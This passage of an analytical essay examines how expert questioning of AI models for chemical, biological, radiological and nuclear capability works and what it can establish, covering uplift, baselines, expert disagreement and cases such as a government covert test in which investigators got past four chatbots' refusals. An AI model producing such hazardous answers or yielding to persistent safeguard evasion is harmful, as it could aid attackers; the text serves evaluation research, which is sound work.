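# Testing AI for nuclear and CBRN capability by expert questioning: what the method can and cannot establish

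## What is being claimed when a model is said to help build a weapon

Developers of large AI models, and the specialists they hire, test whether a model could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion.) Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts these tests into automated question sets, probing by domain experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. In expert questioning, a domain expert questions the model and judges its answers, with no comparison group. Whether or not the answers alarm the expert, the result is harder to interpret than it seems, because "the model can help build a weapon" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

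The New York Times reported in spring 2026 that an AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford, to question its chatbot before release. According to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, the conversation disturbed him so much that he would name neither the company nor the pathogen. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. Alex Sanderford, a manager at Anthropic, replied that producing plausible-sounding text is very different from "giving someone what they'd need to act". SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said such outputs reflect public information, and that experts still expect an attack to require significant expertise.

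These parties partly disagree, but Relman could be right that the answers were correct and dangerous, the companies right that the individual pieces of information were already public, and the other experts right that a reader of those answers would fail in the laboratory.

### The basic terms

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than the same kind of person can do without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes uplift as the advantage the model gives a determined user beyond what open documents, search engines and ordinary software provide. Uplift is material when it exceeds a threshold that the evaluators chose in advance as large enough to matter.

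The baseline is whatever the people without the model may use, and the choice of baseline can settle the result before anyone runs the test. In a trial at Amazon, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) let their comparison group use an ordinary search engine. OpenAI's policy, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) quote in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compares the model with the tools of 2021. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, as the baseline, and rates Beam's contribution to biological weapons as immaterial by that comparison. The same model could add a great deal to the tools of 2021 and almost nothing to an open-weight model released last month. If each new model only has to stay close to the open-weight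 models, a long series of immaterial increases can add up to a large one.

Organisations mean different things by "uplift", as a comparison in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) shows. The research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for assistance to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and when it does, it means the difference between one model version and the next, a comparison that involves no humans. A finding of "no uplift" therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what was measured and what the baseline was.

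A threat chain is the series of steps from choosing a weapon to using it, all of which must succeed. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a biological AI model, lists seven steps for biology, starting with the intention to attack. Some steps depend mostly on information, while others depend on materials and equipment, or on tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that written instructions do not fully convey.

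It is not yet known how much tacit knowledge a chatbot can pass on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and takes this as a sign that models can supply some of it. But that test consisted of questions and answers, so a model can score well on it without making anyone better at using a pipette. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between knowledge-based uplift and "real uplift", where an untrained person becomes able to do the work competently.

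### Five claims

With these terms, the loose statement that a model helps build a weapon comes apart into five claims of increasing strength.

1. The model gave a correct hazardous answer.
2. The answer adds to what is publicly available.
3. People with the model do better than people without it.
4. The gain is enough to complete the whole threat chain.
5. The chance of a real attack rises.

Whether an answer is correct and whether it adds anything are separate questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to fix an old motorcycle that will not start, and a mechanic reads the instructions and finds them correct. If the same instructions are in a workshop manual that anyone can read online, the answer added nothing.

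Suppose instead that the chatbot combines the owner's description of a noise with the age of the machine, and names a fault that no manual mentions. The answer now adds something, but the owner may still get no further than a neighbour who has only the manual, because the advice runs to six pages or refers to a valve that this engine lacks. Both kinds of failure occurred when Romero-Severson and colleagues watched people with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless biological procedure. An early version of the set-up, with voice and video, produced instructions to press a red button on devices that had no red button. The text model that replaced it mostly fixed this, but its users complained that the long answers slowed them down.

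The next test gives fifty owners the chatbot and fifty others the manual and a search engine. The chatbot group does better at both finding the fault and ordering the right part. It is still possible that no engine runs at the end of the day. A seized bolt could stop everyone, because people get a feel for how much force a bolt can take by shearing a few.

Even if some owners do finish the repair, the number of old motorcycles on the road may not change, perhaps because hardly anyone wanted to ride one or because those who did were already paying a mechanic.

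The same gaps appear in weapons evaluations. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants with little training write attack plans on paper, some with a pre-release model and some without. Experts found instruction at the level of an experienced PhD teacher in all four CBRN domains, in 19% to 69% of the conversations they rated, depending on the domain. The model's help reached the size that the team had set as material only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, which had the 69%, the technical graders put the average likelihood that a model-assisted plan would end in delivery of the weapon at 11%. That figure is a judgement about written plans, which nobody carried out. *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly warns that a higher score on its multiple-choice test of chemical knowledge does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability.

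The five claims get harder to establish as the list goes on, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. A chatbot that only repeats the manual may get more engines running than the manual does, because it finds the right page at the right moment. The companies' reply to Relman, "It is all on the internet," therefore answers the claim about new information but not the claim about uplift. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that novices can find and make sense of relevant information faster with a model than with searches alone, so people with the model may do better than people without it even if every fact in its answers is public.

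### From a better step to a likelier attack

Anterola and colleagues express the last two claims mathematically. Expected harm is N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt passes every stage, and H is the harm if it does. P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each factor is the probability of passing one stage after passing all the earlier ones.

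Suppose the motorcycle owner has a 0.2 chance of finding the fault, 0.8 of getting the part, 0.1 of removing the seized bolt and 0.5 of putting everything back. The chance of a successful repair is the product, 0.008. If the chatbot raises the first figure to 0.9 and changes nothing else, the product becomes 0.036. Anterola and colleagues draw cautious reassurance from this structure, because very large gains at the informational stages may not raise P by much while the physical stages stay hard. They are right in absolute terms, since the owner still nearly always fails, but success is now four and a half times as likely. That matters little for a motorcycle. For an event with thousands of casualties, H is so large that multiplying a small probability by four and a half may matter most.

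Two further points weaken the reassurance. First, a stage may have several routes through it. If the owner can try a dealer, a scrapyard or an online seller, each with a 0.4 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Anterola and colleagues make this correction for acquiring materials and for delivery, and warn that a model with a single small number at those stages understates P. Second, help may spread over several steps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* relies on earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, who showed that easing a number of steps raises the possibility of success because it effectively shortens the chain. Their result comes from a model that assumes attackers and events follow a power law (very many small ones, very few large ones), and is not based on data about attackers.

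N is the number of people who try. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes up Holden Karnofsky's argument that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and would want to use one, and that AI could change this by giving the skills to people who have the motive. If that is right, a modest gain in skill for people with the motive matters more than a large gain for everyone else. N could also rise while P stays the same, if a fluent chatbot merely makes the project look feasible. Questioning a model can't show how many people would be affected in either way. Anterola and colleagues set out to derive numerical thresholds, but they assign no values to N or H for biology and find the public evidence too thin to support a number.

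### What the model can do and what the product gives out

Reports often merge the question of what a model can provide with the question of what the deployed product does provide. The two can differ because of safeguards, which are refusal training, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring of use. A refusal is evidence about the safeguards but hardly any about the model's ability. A hazardous answer from a product on public sale is evidence about both, because the model was able to produce it and the safeguards failed to block it on that occasion.

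Tests of unreleased chatbots are easily confused with tests of public ones, as the news coverage of Relman's session shows. Relman questioned a chatbot before its release, and the company then added safeguards that he thought insufficient. Other experts in the same coverage questioned chatbots that anyone could use. The coverage presented both kinds of session as a single story about what chatbots "give" people.

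In a trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues found that a pre-release model gave material uplift in the radiological domain. Amazon then changed the training data and the content filters, and the company reports that the altered model fell below every threshold in a repeat of the test. If the retest is sound, the finding of material radiological uplift does not apply to the version Amazon released.

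Testers can also underrate a model's ability. Elicitation is their effort to get the model's best performance, and a careless prompt can make a capable model look weak. A session that produces nothing alarming may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the safeguards held, or that the tester did not try hard. Zhang raises the narrower question of whether a test should credit the best of five attempts or the best of a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

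With open-weight models, there is little difference between what the model can provide and what it will provide, because people who have downloaded the parameters can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor their use nor recall the model. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their formula with a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. They set it to 1 for a model open to the public through the developer's own service, set it below 1 for restricted access, and allow it to exceed 1 for open weights. The ordering is plausible, but they acknowledge that the sizes in their worked example on cyberattacks are guesses.

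### Whom the model would help

Each of the five claims can be judged true or false only once the user is specified. Zhang adopts a typology from Ouagrham-Gormley's work on weapons programmes. A novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge of a discipline but has never developed a weapon. An expert has both theoretical knowledge and practical experience. Anterola and colleagues put state programmes in a separate tier above the expert team.

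A novice, a trained scientist and a state programme need different kinds of help. The novice needs nearly everything, including enough background to understand the answer. The scientist has that background and may need only information outside their specialty, or a faster way through the literature. A state programme can hire specialists and build laboratories, so textbook chemistry from a chatbot is of little use to it, but help with one difficult engineering problem, or saving a few months, might matter a lot. An answer that in theory greatly improves a novice's chances may therefore be useless to a state programme, and vice versa.

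Most safety policies focus on novices, and Gupta and colleagues designed their trial accordingly. They excluded people with no technical training, reasoning that such people could not act on the guidance. They also excluded people with substantial expertise, arguing that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. That seems wrong for a controlled trial, where experts with the model would be compared with experts without it and their existing skill would cancel out. Their other reason is better: the policies concern whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before. That justifies the choice of question but leaves open whether experts gain more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a continuing debate. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would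 assist "moderately-resourced state programs", a concern that no trial on novices can address.

Attackers also differ in more than skill. Zhang's scheme has six attributes: skill with AI tools, prior knowledge of the weapon domain, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. A small extremist cell might be poor and badly equipped, yet knowledgeable and patient, so neither "low-skilled" nor "well-resourced" would describe it. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers to see which attackers they describe. Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors", and several describe no CBRN actor. Radiological and nuclear actors get the least attention. Even the skill scale fails in the nuclear domain, because ordinary physics courses teach little about weapons and the main obstacle is scarce material; Gupta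 and colleagues set no minimum education there.

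## How experts question models, and what they have reported

Most of the public evidence that AI models give correct and dangerous answers about weapons comes from experts who read the answers and gave an opinion. Their methods have differed considerably, so a reader told only that "experts tested the model" doesn't know who chose the questions, whether anyone counted the harmless answers, or whether the experts talked to the model themselves.

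### Four forms of the method

In a free conversation, an expert asks whatever seems worth asking and can follow up on unexpected replies. This is how Relman came across answers to questions he hadn't asked. The only record is the expert's overall impression and, at best, a transcript.

Experts' accounts of questioning a model usually leave out the dull replies. For example, a mechanic who spends a day asking a chatbot about old motorcycles may report one brilliant diagnosis and forget forty ordinary replies. Another mechanic would have asked other questions, and the same question may get a different reply the next morning. The mechanic also can't help steering the chatbot, because someone who knows engines notices a wrong reply and asks again, whereas an owner without that knowledge would already have started acting on it.

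Structured expert probing deals with some of this by fixing the topics, procedure and rating scales in advance. The mechanic might get a list of thirty faults, put each to the chatbot three times, and score every reply from one to five for accuracy and separately for completeness. The scores then include the dull replies, and a second mechanic can repeat the exercise to see whether the scores agree. But nobody will discover anything that isn't on the list. And if one of the scales is for whether the reply would help a beginner, a mechanic with thirty years' experience still has to guess.

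With a fixed question set, experts write the answers as well as the questions. Software can then put the same questions to every new model and calculate the percentage correct without the experts. Zhang's taxonomy treats question sets as a separate kind of test, but they belong here because experts still decide, in advance, what counts as correct. This is the easiest of the four forms to repeat, so it is the best for tracking change over time. But it leaves out the user, who might misread an answer or give up halfway through, and it can only include questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong against the key.

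Experts can also review conversations that other people held. The graders in the Amazon trial rated participants' chats, and newspapers and developers have asked experts to review transcripts from scientists and ordinary users. This removes the steering problem, because the expert sees what the user got from the model. But transcripts don't show what the user understood or did next. The result also depends heavily on who picked the transcripts, since people seldom send experts the unremarkable ones.

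### Fixed questions: the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test dates from April 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, it covers laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting. The topics could matter to someone with bad intentions, but the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. A correct answer is therefore one that a virologist might want in routine work, and a high score is only indirect evidence that the model would answer a hazardous question correctly.

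o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on this test. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* says GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beat "most human virologists". Both can be true, since the researchers tested several models and "most" may mean much less than 94%.

The 94% is the model's rank against the human test-takers, not the share of questions it answered correctly. On a hard enough test, a model could get half the questions wrong and still finish ahead of nearly everyone. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that on a related test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, each human expert answered a subset of questions matched to their own specialty. That favours the humans, so a model that beats them is impressive, but it also means that the human and model scores are based on different sets of questions.

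By November 2026, high scores were no longer limited to one developer. Beam's developers place their model among the highest performers on the text-only part of the virology test. The full version they cite has 279 questions, of which 172 need images and 107 do not. They warn against reading their result as a score on the whole test. It would be just as wrong to treat the difference between a text-only score and a full-test score from 2025 as progress.

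A high score doesn't contradict the developers' rating of Beam as immaterial for biological weapons, because the open-weight models in that comparison may contain nearly as much relevant knowledge.

The test has a human baseline, but it doesn't measure uplift because no participant uses the model. The result indirectly supports the first of the five claims. It also gives some reason to believe the second, that the answers add to what is public, because knowledge that most specialists lack is probably not easy to look up.

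### GPT-4 before its release

The best-documented early case of free conversation took place in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when the company gave early versions to experts it had chosen and asked them to look for dangerous behaviour. One of them, Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described her part to Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*. She spent about 10 hours on it, mostly with a version that lacked safety training, so she was largely testing the model's knowledge rather than its refusals.

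She had wanted to know whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than Google. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said, adding that perhaps she just wasn't malicious. She found the detailed, procedural style of the answers "a little bit novel", but no rigorous test compared the speed of working with and without GPT-4.

Kahn studies how AI could make unintended conflict between countries more or less likely. She mainly examined disinformation, hacking, and the corruption of data that military systems depend on, so her findings were not quite an expert's all-clear on weapons of mass destruction. Other testers knew about chemical weapons and the verification of nuclear warheads, but none of those Gaulkin contacted would say exactly what they had tried.

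OpenAI expressed more concern in the system card it published with the model (a document that describes a model's tests and risks), concluding that GPT-4 "could alter the information available to proliferators, especially in comparison to traditional search tools". It thought the main danger was that the model could find public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert, which would shorten the research. The testers also found that the model could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and suggest improvements.

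Kahn's calm and OpenAI's concern came out of the same exercise. Both may have been reasonable, since different people were testing different subjects, but an outsider can't tell because the card contains few specific examples about weapons. Sarah Shoker, who led that work at OpenAI, said the aim was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That is a sensible policy, but it leaves little to check. OpenAI's statement about search tools, which is also a claim about uplift, may well have been right, but the evidence for it was a set of conversations.

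Specialists who read the card disagreed about how much this mattered. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks noted that the model didn't seem to supply the scientific steps that come after someone has the materials. John Burden, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone who wants such a weapon, though he thought the time saved could be worrying.

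It is also unclear whether any testers had the add-ons that let GPT-4 search live websites, so the testing may have drawn out less than users could get from the model a few weeks later. Kahn limited her conclusion to the model "as it stands by itself" and valued the testing mostly as an exploratory exercise. Of the five claims, the testing supported only the first, through the other testers' findings. The results are not evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

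### The conversations that scientists gave to The New York Times

Three years later, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, in The New York Times, reported on conversations that biosecurity experts had held with chatbots. The experts had shared more than a dozen of these conversations, according to the syndicated version in The Star, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). The article combines several exercises that are best considered separately.

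Relman questioned the unreleased chatbot in his home office one evening in the summer of 2025. Its answers covered choosing a target and avoiding capture as well as the biology. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so nobody outside it can find out which model he questioned or whether a later version still behaves the same way. The article doesn't say how long he had been testing before that evening.

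Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, has questioned chatbots for years. He shared transcripts from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others he considered too dangerous. In his best-known exercise, in 2023, he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He judged its instructions, which included what to buy, to be accurate. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

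Someone acted on the chatbot's answers and obtained materials, the box of test tubes, which is more than most expert questioning produces. But he was a genetic engineer who presumably could have managed without ChatGPT, and he stopped before the assembly. The case shows that an expert with a chatbot can get that far, but not how far a novice would get, or the same expert with only a search engine.

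A third scientist, who requested anonymity, asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The reply ran to 8,000 words. He found it not entirely accurate but thought it could still have helped a malicious person significantly. His training equips him to identify the errors, but it is much harder to know whether a malicious person would have got past them, since that depends on who the person is.

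The Times then showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. This improved the test because the answers were no longer judged only by the people who had sought them. The article quotes some of the seven but gives no scores or tally. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced actors often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai, compared building a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it. He too was more concerned about experienced people, who are not the focus of most companies' safety policies.

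The companies said that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Their reply is often reported instead as a claim that everything in the chats was already public. SFist, for example, attributes that claim to all three. In the text that The Star carries, only Google makes it about the transcripts. Google said its biology experts had concluded that the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, contained public information and were not harmful. OpenAI said that one conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

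In their replies, Google denies the second claim and OpenAI denies the third. A thorough search of the literature could test the second, but only a comparison of people could test the third. Google's team and Esvelt seem to have read the same Gemini transcripts and reached opposite conclusions about the danger, and neither side has published the criteria it used.

Anthropic's disagreement with Esvelt, by contrast, is over whether a recipe would work at all. Claude had given him the recipe, for a toxin meant for rodents, and he said a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Sanderford questioned whether it would work in the answer about plausible-sounding text. A laboratory could in principle settle this, but nobody is likely to publish the attempt.

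The transcripts support the first claim reasonably well, at least for some answers. The second claim is in dispute. There are only opinions on uplift, though they come from people who know how this work is done. Readers also can't tell from the article how often such answers occur, because the scientists chose which conversations to share.

### Real users' conversations

All these cases are limited because the questions came from experts. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on questions from the public. Hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) says that queries surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, and dates the Journal's investigation to 25 July. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries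 concerned poisons (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026).

Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people the Journal described as familiar with the matter. The phrase is a newspaper's report of what unnamed people said about the verdict of unnamed experts. The accounts of the investigation do not give the number of exchanges the experts read, the number they found accurate or the standard they applied.

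The most quoted detail is the judgement that a person with high-school biology could follow the instructions. Herald Business attributes it to the outside experts, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI's employees. Either way, it was an estimate of what a teenager would understand, not the result of asking teenagers to explain the text back, let alone do anything with it.

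The accounts also differ on how many requests got through. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says that OpenAI's safeguards blocked the majority of such requests, but Pearl and The Decoder don't mention this. If that is right, the exchanges that the experts called accurate come from the minority that were not blocked. The model in these accounts appears to be GPT-5, which The Decoder says OpenAI flagged internally as high-risk that summer and downgraded in the autumn.

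The Journal's material has one advantage over everything else in this section, because Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implies that nobody was playing a part. An expert may misjudge what a dangerous amateur would ask, and here the amateurs' questions were on file. But asking a question doesn't show that someone tried to act on the answer. Hundreds of people asked, and some may have been novelists, worried parents or bored students. OpenAI suspended the accounts without telling the authorities. It said it refers queries to the police when it considers them credible, real-world dangers, which suggests that it didn't consider these to be.

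At least one person who consulted a chatbot seems to have been serious about an attack. In August 2025 police in Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told The New York Times that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information already available online. The case can't show whether the tools helped him get any further, and as a physician he was not a novice as most safety policies use the term.

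Like the Times transcripts, the Journal's exchanges support the first claim. They leave the second unresolved, as The Decoder states explicitly, and nobody compared the users with people who had only a search engine. The number of people who asked is a very rough guide to how many might attempt an attack.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

In the most elaborate of the 2026 exercises, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested four chatbots on a bombing and on an attack on the electrical grid. The exercise did not concern CBRN weapons, but it is relevant here because it used expert questioning and people will cite the result in arguments about CBRN.

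Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the work. The GAO dated its report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November as GAO-27-108814, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), investigators picked the four most-used platforms and tested the consumer versions available in the spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. All four at first refused at least some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

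The GAO randomised which chatbot got which scenario. This is much weaker than randomising people, as a clinical trial does, because there was no group working without a chatbot for comparison.

The checking was more thorough than in any of the newspaper cases. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) describes investigators doing their own research, consulting experts and visiting sites. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The checks also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers left out of a plan, and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI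 Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

The GAO's overall verdict was "largely viable", a judgement made without a scale that another team could apply. The investigators modified some of the checks for safety and did not try every instruction. The GAO said it had assessed whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

It is also unclear how much of these plans came from the chatbots. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that the investigators assembled them from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. The GAO pointed to its methodology and answered that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. This is a fair defence of the claim that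 ChatGPT helped, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because a viable plan shaped by an experienced investigator is weak evidence about what someone without that experience would have produced.

Anthropic objected, more basically, that the GAO could not measure uplift without a baseline. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. It also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and could not be used to compare platforms. Hassan nonetheless said that a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". The investigators got plans within that time, but they were professionals, and the GAO had noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

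The companies also counted individual responses or prompts, while the GAO counted sessions. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and said that three (less than 1%) fell short of its policies. One company told the GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third drew harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something safer. The safeguards failed in all four of the GAO's sessions. The session is the better unit for assessing someone who can keep asking all day, since a single success may be enough. The rate per response matters more for judging what would happen with an ordinary user who asks once and gives up.

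OpenAI gave the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that it refused the prompts behind the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified the result. Replaying old prompts is also an easier test than the original, because the investigators adjusted their questions as they went and would presumably have done so again for a new model.

One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A test that records only the models' answers would miss these actions. Even a delayed response from monitoring could matter against an attacker who needs weeks to prepare.

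Of the five claims, the GAO established the first for explosives and the grid, with better checks than usual. It did not try to establish the second or third. Its statement that the investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had carried out the plans comes close to the fourth, but it rests on expert opinion and partial checks because nobody carried them out. These findings do not transfer directly to biological or nuclear weapons, for which the materials and skills are much harder to get.

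Repeating the test would help, but the GAO has not published the prompts or said which chatbot produced which plan. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked the GAO for any further detail it could share to help the company reproduce the results.

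## What follows from an expert's verdict, and what does not

Expert questioning is a better method than a trial for establishing that a model can give a correct hazardous answer. One such answer is an existence proof, which shows that something happened at least once but not how often it happens. An existence proof needs no comparison group. If a developer says that its model will not explain a dangerous procedure, and a virologist gets a correct explanation from it, the developer is wrong, however many harmless answers the virologist also got.

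Gupta and colleagues, whose study was a trial, accept this. They value red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) for finding failure modes and existence proofs. But they object that it gives no stable basis for saying whether access to a model produces material uplift across a population of non-experts.

Expert questioning can also find dangers that nobody listed beforehand. Before the Amazon trial began, the team had fixed the weapon, the target, the attacker's budget and the stages of the plan. The stages did not include the attacker's escape, so a model would have earned no credit for planning one well. The answers that alarmed Relman were unprompted, so nobody could have written a scoring rule for them in advance.

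Expert questioning is also fast. Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and needed four to six expert gradings of each plan. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Nobody could run Amazon's trial in three days, but an expert can ask a few hundred questions in that time. When developers release new models every few months, the results of a slow test may describe a model that few people still use.

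Experts can also tell a correct answer from a plausible one, which other raters often can't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators whose harm ratings differed by 100 points between requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The paper gives technical content about nuclear reactors as an example of material that such annotators may be unable to assess. A reactor engineer should do better, though that is not one of the paper's findings.

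### From a hazardous answer to a more capable person

An expert's verdict does not measure uplift, which is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do with the baseline tools. The expert has observed at most the first and has to estimate the second from memory, as in "a student would never find this." That estimate may be good, but specialists are not especially well placed to make it, because most of them stopped looking for introductory material years ago and may not know what a search engine now returns.

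Experts catch errors that a novice would act on, and their questions can also improve the answers they judge. A good question contains knowledge, such as the right technical term or the stage at which the work usually fails, so a model may answer it better than a vague one. The transcript doesn't separate the expert's contribution from the model's.

Experts may also underestimate how useful the model is to a novice, because they rarely ask for the elementary explanations that a novice needs most.

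To keep graders' own knowledge out of the plans, Gupta and colleagues told them not to supply missing details. But the participants had worked under time pressure, so the instructions also let graders give a high completeness score to a step in bare bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the rest. Those graders had to guess what the writer knew, whereas an expert in a free conversation with an AI has no such instructions and has to guess what an imaginary novice knows.

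Reporting only the memorable answers makes an expert's verdict even harder to interpret. A tester who asks a fairly safe model many questions may end up with three alarming transcripts, and so may a tester who asks a dangerous model only a few. Readers can't tell the two models apart unless they know how many questions each tester asked.

Developers have the opposite incentive. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that some developers report only the results they obtained with safeguards in place. Those results understate how dangerous the model would be if someone later got past the safeguards. A reader who compares a scientist's transcripts with a company's report may therefore be comparing one model's most dangerous answers with another's safest.

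### Why experts disagree

Two people who read the same answer may give different verdicts because they are answering different questions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a paper on scoring attempts to draw harmful output from models, separates instruction compliance (whether the model did what the request asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). Under its scoring rule, an attempt to get fake news succeeded only if annotators saw a plausible harmful consequence, but an attempt involving weapons or hacking succeeded if the model complied by giving steps, even if the steps would not work.

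That rule is sensible for finding out whether a model refuses, but a study using it could report a high success rate for weapons requests without obtaining a single correct hazardous answer. The paper also notes that judgements of consequence depend on what the annotator already knows, so two specialists who agree on the rule may still judge the same answer differently.

Agreement seems especially hard to reach on severe harms. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) measured agreement among annotators who were not CBRN specialists and, for one of its four models, found more than 20% disagreement at the high end of the harmfulness scale. The study also discarded people's ratings of answers to their own prompts, to avoid bias. In a free conversation with a model, the expert who asks the question usually also judges the answer, and may be proud of having got it.

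The Amazon trial has figures for CBRN specialists. Technical experts, who knew the science, and operational experts, who knew terrorism, organised crime or police work, both estimated the chance that a model-assisted plan would succeed as a whole. These are their averages:

| Domain and outcome | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical: weapon delivered | 11% | 23% |
| Chemical: mass casualties | 11% | 19% |
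| Biological: weapon delivered | 7% | 25% |
| Biological: mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological: weapon delivered | 23% | 25% |
| Radiological: mass casualties | 21% | 21% |
| Nuclear: material delivered | 8% | 14% |

The two groups nearly agree about radiological plans, but their estimates for mass casualties in biology differ more than sevenfold. Perhaps the biologists saw technical mistakes that a former police officer would have no reason to notice.

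Gupta and colleagues compared these estimates with thresholds they had derived from records of past plots. The threshold for mass casualties in biology was 4%. The technical experts' average was below it, and the operational experts' average was far above it. The team used the lower average, so the biological plans stayed under the threshold. A good argument for this choice is that an attack needs both the science and the operation to work. Still, using the higher average would have put the plans over the threshold without any change in the model or the plans themselves.

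Averages also hide disagreement within each group. The team called in another expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. One expert could therefore put the chance of success at 5% and another at 34% without prompting a further opinion, even in a trial with written guidelines and several graders per plan. When a newspaper quotes one alarmed scientist, readers can't tell whether other experts would agree.

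### Counting answers and steps

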